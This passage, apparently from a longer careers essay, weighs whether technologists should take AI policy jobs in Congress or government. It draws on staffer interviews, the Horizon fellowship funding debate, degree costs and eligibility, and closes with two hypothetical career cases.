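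- Members who all want a privacy law disagree once they see the details.
- Neither the White House nor the party leaders united behind one bill.
- Scandals that might have forced a vote came before anyone had a well-developed text ready.

More technologists might have helped with the last of these by preparing the text earlier, but they would have made little difference to the others.

### Whom senior staff trust

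Sheril Kirshenbaum, a former Senate science fellow, interviewed 26 current and former senior legislative staffers between March and September 2022 for *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024). Fifteen had last worked in Democratic offices and eleven in Republican ones, and all had drafted science legislation. She asked where they would look for information on genetically modified organisms, climate change and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Most didn't know enough about the three subjects to approach them differently.

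She ranked their sources by how often they mentioned each one and how favourably:

1. Their party's leaders
2. Staff who work for committees
3. Online searches
4. People in the member's state or district
5. Colleagues on the staff
6. Congress's research services and other government sources
7. Lobbyists for industry
8. Scientists at universities
9. Think tanks
10. Non-governmental organisations

Kirshenbaum's ranking has no scores, so the gap between lobbyists and academic scientists could be tiny. She found her interviewees through her own contacts and theirs. She did the interviews and most of the analysis alone, though a second reader checked 30% of the transcripts. None of the three topics she studied was AI. She finished the study before ChatGPT came out, so staff may now look up more for themselves than the ranking suggests.

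The ranking is still a decent argument for taking a government job instead of advising from outside. An engineer who writes to Congress from a university belongs to the eighth-ranked group. The same engineer would rank fifth as a colleague on a member's staff and second on a committee's staff. The job doesn't bring trust automatically, though, because the longest-serving staff relied most on people they had known for years, and a fellow may serve only ten months.

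Experience also seems to protect staff from lobbyists. More than half of the interviewees considered industry lobbyists an important source, largely because lobbyists knew the subject and its history. One Democrat warned that lobbyists "can run circles around" an office without the institutional memory to judge for itself. Shorr's interviewees thought technical knowledge offered this protection, and both groups could be right, but Congress has trouble keeping experienced staff. Kirshenbaum explains in *Left out of the Room Where it Happens*, a paper based on the same interviews, that low pay drives many people to leave.

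Party recommendations, at the top of the ranking, came up in 25 of the 26 interviews, and staffers often looked for evidence to support a position their party already held. "Politics drove decision making more than actual evidence," one Republican told Kirshenbaum. A technologist's advice probably matters most before the party has taken a position, or on details that the leadership doesn't care about. The definition of a chip threshold could be such a detail, though the leadership may start to care if a chipmaker complains.

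### Who pays the fellows

If fellows gain influence by becoming trusted colleagues, their funders may gain influence too. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made this objection prominent in October 2023. Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI development.

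Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Federal law allows such funding. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

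The critics Politico quoted had different complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon hid the original source of the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden those companies most.

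Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. However, Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it didn't expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

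Lazzaro (2023), summarising the Politico report for Fortune, called the influence covert. That word is too strong for the fellows' placements, many of which Politico found on Horizon's own website. Skaggs's complaint about the source of the money is more reasonable.

Horizon's rules cover donors who give instructions, but a donor can have influence without giving any. Paying for fellows who know about AI and biosecurity puts more staff in Congress who think those subjects matter, even if each fellow is independent. Any foundation that pays for health policy fellows has the same kind of influence. The offices told Politico that senior staff supervised the fellows, and Politico didn't report a case of a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor.

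Horizon's funding has since grown. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its main concern was fellows who had worked on export controls, a policy that many effective altruists support.

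Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, so this work fits poorly with Stretton's accusation that the AI industry is placing its own staff in Congress. It fits better with the accusation that fellows advance the priorities of effective altruists, though a source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of both effective altruism and the controls. Horizon said the host offices decide what fellows work on.

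Horizon fellows' association with effective altruism may now be a handicap. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". A Republican office that agrees with the administration may hesitate to take a Horizon fellow, whatever that fellow believes.

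Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly approves of privately funded fellowships, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

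## Credentials, policy skills and personal fit

Most AI policy jobs require much less technical knowledge than AI research does. 80,000 Hours says applicants need "enough fluency to engage seriously with the technology" but don't have to be machine learning researchers. For think tank jobs, *Techies Wanted* says that either a bachelor's degree in computer science with a couple of AI classes or a couple of years at a machine learning start-up should be enough.

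Christopher Parsons, a manager at Ontario's privacy regulator, also asks for fluency, by which he means being able to follow a cybersecurity specialist and ask sensible questions without being able to build the system. He and some colleagues studied police cameras that read licence plates, and began by asking what it meant statistically that the software read 80–90% of plates correctly. They concluded that the police had misunderstood the technology and therefore misjudged its effect on privacy. Parsons thinks a policy adviser could have worked this out too, but only with some knowledge of computer vision and statistics, or help from a colleague who had it.

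The Belfer Center's interviewees set a higher bar for Congress. Most, though not all, thought junior STEM staff would be less useful than experienced ones, partly because colleagues would find experienced people more credible. This is compatible with the low bar in *Techies Wanted*. A 23-year-old who has taken two AI classes may know enough to notice that a chip threshold is badly drawn, but would still have to convince the legislative director.

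Knowledge beyond that level often goes unused. In *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr writes that the fellows knew far more than a congressional office could use. One fellow described the job as finding where their knowledge overlapped with the member's interests, then looking for something nobody else in the office was doing.

If a couple of AI classes are enough technical training for a policy job, technologists can easily meet that requirement. But lawyers can take the same classes, which weakens the case that the job needs a technologist. Technologists would then have an advantage only while few lawyers take them, except in work that requires much more training, such as testing AI models or designing controls built into chips.

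### What a degree adds

Congress has no standard credential for staff. Members set their own hiring policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2020). 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees*, a guide based partly on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals, describes Congress as the policy employer that cares least about degrees, though committees care more than personal offices. Federal agencies and think tanks care a good deal. The guide compares the main options roughly as follows.

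| Degree | Usual length in the US | What it adds | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's | 1–2 years | Contacts, knowledge of procedure, practice in writing memos | Agencies, think tanks, a change of career into policy |
| Law degree | 3 years | Legal training and a well-paid fallback | Government legal work, legal advocacy |
| PhD | 5–6 years | Research expertise, usually with funding | Senior science policy and funding posts, senior think-tank research |
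| Technical master's | About 2 years | Technical knowledge and credibility | Science and technology policy |

Most federal agencies rank jobs from GS-1 to GS-15, and a degree affects the grade at which someone can start. A bachelor's degree can qualify someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9 and a PhD for GS-11, though relevant experience can often substitute. 80,000 Hours warns that people without a graduate degree may struggle to reach senior posts, although it also found in federal personnel data that 42.5% of employees at GS-15 had only an undergraduate degree. Many of them may be managers with little say over policy, however, and at the Office of Management and Budget in the White House, almost 90% of staff had a graduate degree.

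Older think tanks tend to have a larger share of scholars with PhDs. The guide cites figures from Daniel Drezner's *The Ideas Industry* (2017) showing that 53% of scholars at a group of think tanks founded before 1960 had PhDs, compared with 13% at those founded after 1980. An engineer without a doctorate may therefore do better at a newer think tank.

80,000 Hours doesn't recommend a STEM PhD as a way into policy, because it takes years and teaches little about government. For people who want a degree to enter policy, it usually suggests a policy master's, preferably in Washington, where students can often work in policy while they study. Engineers may already know some of the material. One student who had majored in applied mathematics found the core economics and statistics classes redundant.

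Congressional staff see some value in these degrees too. *How to Climb the Hill*, a guide by Thomas and Clein based on interviews with 74 staffers, reports that legislative assistants were the group most likely to call an advanced degree useful. They manage a set of policy subjects, so an engineer would probably want the same job. *Science & Technology*, a careers page from APSIA, an association of international affairs schools, goes further and suggests that political, economic and regional knowledge may matter more than technical skills in policymaking jobs. APSIA's members sell training in those subjects, so its bias is the opposite of TechCongress's.

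80,000 Hours puts tuition for a master's at the top policy schools at $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid, or $62,000 to $132,000 for two years. It also reports that congressional staff with a master's earn about $15,000 a year more than those with only a bachelor's. Even if the degree caused the whole difference, the extra pay would take roughly four to nine years to cover full tuition.

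A fellowship teaches some of the same things as policy school and pays a salary. Khan, who manages outreach at TechCongress, calls its fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress". But TechCongress accepts a far smaller share of applicants than the top policy schools, which accept perhaps 15–50%. A technologist set on policy could reasonably apply to both.

### Can technologists learn the rest?

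The argument for moving into policy assumes that technologists can pick up the non-technical part of the job. Current and former staffers and nonprofit leaders told the Belfer Center what this part includes:

- explaining things to people who aren't scientists;
- accepting that evidence is one influence on policy among many, and being ready for decisions that go against it;
- flexibility, empathy, respect for what others know, and some political sense;
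- adapting quickly to a job with a steep learning curve.

According to the Belfer Center, people can learn how policymaking works faster than they can learn to be flexible and adaptable. A course in congressional procedure will therefore help an engineer who doesn't know how committees amend bills more than one who struggles to accept losing an argument when they are right.

Shorr's interviews with fellows and their supervisors contain evidence on both sides. The fellow who credited their success to being "an activist more than a technologist" said that what mattered was thinking strategically and breaking problems into small pieces, and that deep expertise is useless without a practical sense of what policy can achieve. One supervisor said fellows often lack "the ability to apply a political filter". They can see that a policy would improve things, but don't ask whether anyone will notice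 or whether people at home will read about it in the local paper.

Another fellow arrived not knowing what policymaking was and at first thought colleagues were only pretending to work, because they talked all day. The fellow eventually realized that talking was their work, because it was how they compared competing views before advising someone with a great deal of power.

Yet most of the fellows seem to have adjusted quickly. After two months, one covered for a colleague who had left until the office found a replacement. A committee staffer thought another fellow was ready to hold his own meetings after a couple of months. That fellow said that at first he had probably made more work for the office than he saved, and that nobody formally taught him anything. He learned by watching and taking small tasks from people who were swamped.

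Two months is fast for learning a new profession, but it is a fifth of the ten months that early-career fellows now get. TechCongress had also selected these people, and an office had then agreed to host them. One supervisor deliberately checks in job interviews whether candidates pick up on social cues. So this evidence shows that technologists chosen partly for their social judgement can learn the job, but not that most technologists can.

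Khan thinks inexperience can even be an advantage, because fellows who have never worked in government bring creativity, an entrepreneurial attitude and unusual ways of solving problems. But she is encouraging hesitant people to apply, and she doesn't compare fellows with and without policy experience. Shorr, by contrast, wanted every class to include at least one or two people with policy backgrounds, because they were such helpful mentors to the others.

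Knowing the subject isn't enough either. Several fellows told Thomas and Clein that the hard part was turning what they knew into something a member or staffer could use quickly. One of them, Anita Rao, created a "5G Academy" that condensed the technical material on mobile networks for lawmakers who had very little time.

### How much social skill?

80,000 Hours ranks relationship-building alongside expertise, while *Techies Wanted* says most of the roles it covers need no unusual social skill. The two sources largely describe different jobs.

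80,000 Hours, writing about government, warns that networking, status and influence matter in Washington as well as merit. It says it isn't unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of policy to have 20 to 30 informal conversations over coffee. *Techies Wanted* also covers information security, forecasting and hardware research, where someone can contribute without ever meeting a politician.

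Some disagreement remains even about Congress. *Techies Wanted* asks for "adequate" social skills there, not an elected official's charisma, which suggests a minimum above which a technologist can rely on expertise. 80,000 Hours implies that being better liked and trusted keeps paying off. Thomas and Clein's interviews favour 80,000 Hours, at least for promotion. They found no formal system for matching people to vacancies or getting a good idea to the right committee aide, so both depend on personal contacts. A former legislative director told them that "knowing where to find answers is currency here". (Their employer, Leadership Connect, sells contact information for government staff, so it has a reason to stress relationships.)

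Technologists who dislike socializing may already have some of the social skills that help in policy work, such as following up reliably and knowing whom to call.

### When politics decides

A sceptic could still object that politicians often understand an issue well enough but vote the other way because of their party, donors or voters. Most of the staffers Kirshenbaum interviewed took their party's recommendations into account, and a technologist can't do much about those.

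The Belfer Center concedes most of this. It says more STEM staff won't persuade members of Congress that humans cause climate change "if their political incentives dictate that they pretend otherwise", or get them to defy powerful figures in their own party. It argues that Congress would still be better off with more expertise. That is probably true, but the Center doesn't say how much better off, and someone deciding whether to leave a research job needs to know that.

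A stronger reply is that incentives affect whether Congress acts more than whether the resulting law works. 80,000 Hours uses the opioid crisis as an example. Voters wanted action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but these dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022. This doesn't prove that more experts on the staff would have anticipated the fentanyl problem.

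The objection also applies more to some subjects than others. Several people who worked on cybersecurity told Shorr that it was bipartisan and fairly uncontroversial, while net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally) split the parties sharply. Even on less divisive subjects, one fellow noticed that staff were careful not to press companies or agencies harder than their party usually did. Supervisors disagreed about how to handle this. One office kept fellows away from politically charged topics, while a senior staffer elsewhere thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed.

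Someone who couldn't bear to see a member of Congress ignore their correct memo for political reasons should probably not work there.

### Eligibility and costs

Some people can rule themselves out quickly. Most federal jobs require US citizenship and either living in Washington or spending a lot of time there. Green card holders can get some congressional jobs, though it is harder for them, and most think-tank jobs are open to foreigners. Some national security jobs require a security clearance, which can take many months to get. According to *Techies Wanted*, most executive branch jobs also exclude anyone who has used illegal drugs, including marijuana, in the past year.

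Partisanship is harder to avoid. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffer* says applicants should be willing to join a party and work on policies they may disagree with. For many jobs, even past donations can tie a person to one party, including donations an engineer made years before considering a political career.

The work can also be exhausting, with long hours, little job security and frequent changes of colleagues and bosses. Pay is generally lower than in the private sector, though one of Shorr's former fellows wanted to return to public service even with a significant pay cut. Some STEM professionals told the Belfer Center's researchers they also worried that private employers might see policy work as a waste of a degree.

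The biggest thing a strong researcher gives up by taking a policy job may be their research, so the same job can be a much larger sacrifice for one person than for another who would be an equally good policy adviser.

Finally, policy work can do harm, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is higher in government than in most other AI governance jobs, because even small government policies have large effects and are hard to reverse. A well-meaning staffer might tie AI safety to one political camp, falsely reassure people that the risks are under control, or help suppress a technology that would have been very beneficial. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a policy helped.

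Technologists may be particularly prone to one version of this, overconfidence outside their own field, which worried one of Shorr's fellows. Colleagues may believe a technical claim they can't check, so a technologist speaking outside their field can mislead an office more easily than a generalist, whom colleagues expect to be guessing.

### Two people considering the move

A hypothetical machine learning engineer has ten years' experience, does good safety research at an AI company and dislikes politics. The engineer has far more technical knowledge than any policy job requires, and the seniority that most of the Belfer Center's interviewees wanted. The argument's first three premises are that technical literacy is rare, that AI policy needs it and that staff have influence. If they are true, they support the engineer moving into policy.

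The last two don't, at least for Congress. Someone who dislikes partisan argument may never learn to enjoy a job full of it, and would give up valuable research to find out. A post testing AI models for a government agency, or designing ways to verify how companies use their chips, looks much better. The engineer would need less political skill and would give up less, because they would still be doing technical work.

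*Launchpad*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's careers newsletter, says nearly every policy employer wants to see that an applicant can explain a complex issue clearly and set out the options. The engineer could test their fit for this work by spending a weekend on a two-page policy memo about, say, where to set a chip threshold, then asking a think-tank researcher and a congressional aide to criticise it. These readers will probably want to cut most of the technical detail and ask who would oppose the proposal. If the engineer finds those questions interesting, they may dislike the socialising around politics rather than politics itself. If the questions seem like a distraction from the right answer, research is the better choice.

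The second invented person has just finished a computer science degree with two AI classes, and spent last summer working on a winning campaign for the House. Going into policy would mean giving up little research, though perhaps a good software salary. This graduate has already shown on the campaign that they can cope with long hours and partisan colleagues. The work also gave them contacts in one party, but made jobs with the other unlikely.

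The graduate's weakness is their lack of influence. They have just enough technical knowledge to meet the standard in *Techies Wanted*, but probably too little experience to impress the Belfer Center's interviewees. Their first job would most likely be as a staff assistant, answering phones and giving tours, or as a correspondent, drafting letters to constituents. Thomas and Clein say neither job usually comes with responsibility for a policy area. The move could still make sense as the start of a career, but less so if the graduate expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within a year or two.

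This graduate already knows they like campaigns, and a congressional internship is a fairly cheap way to find out whether they still like politics when the work is reading a 60-page bill. Ideally, they would intern with the member whose campaign they worked on. Many internships are now paid, although moving to Washington can still use up savings. *Launchpad* suggests treating the internship as an experiment and noticing which tasks are energising. The graduate should ask to research a bill and to draft a letter to a constituent about AI, which would also serve as a writing sample for applications.
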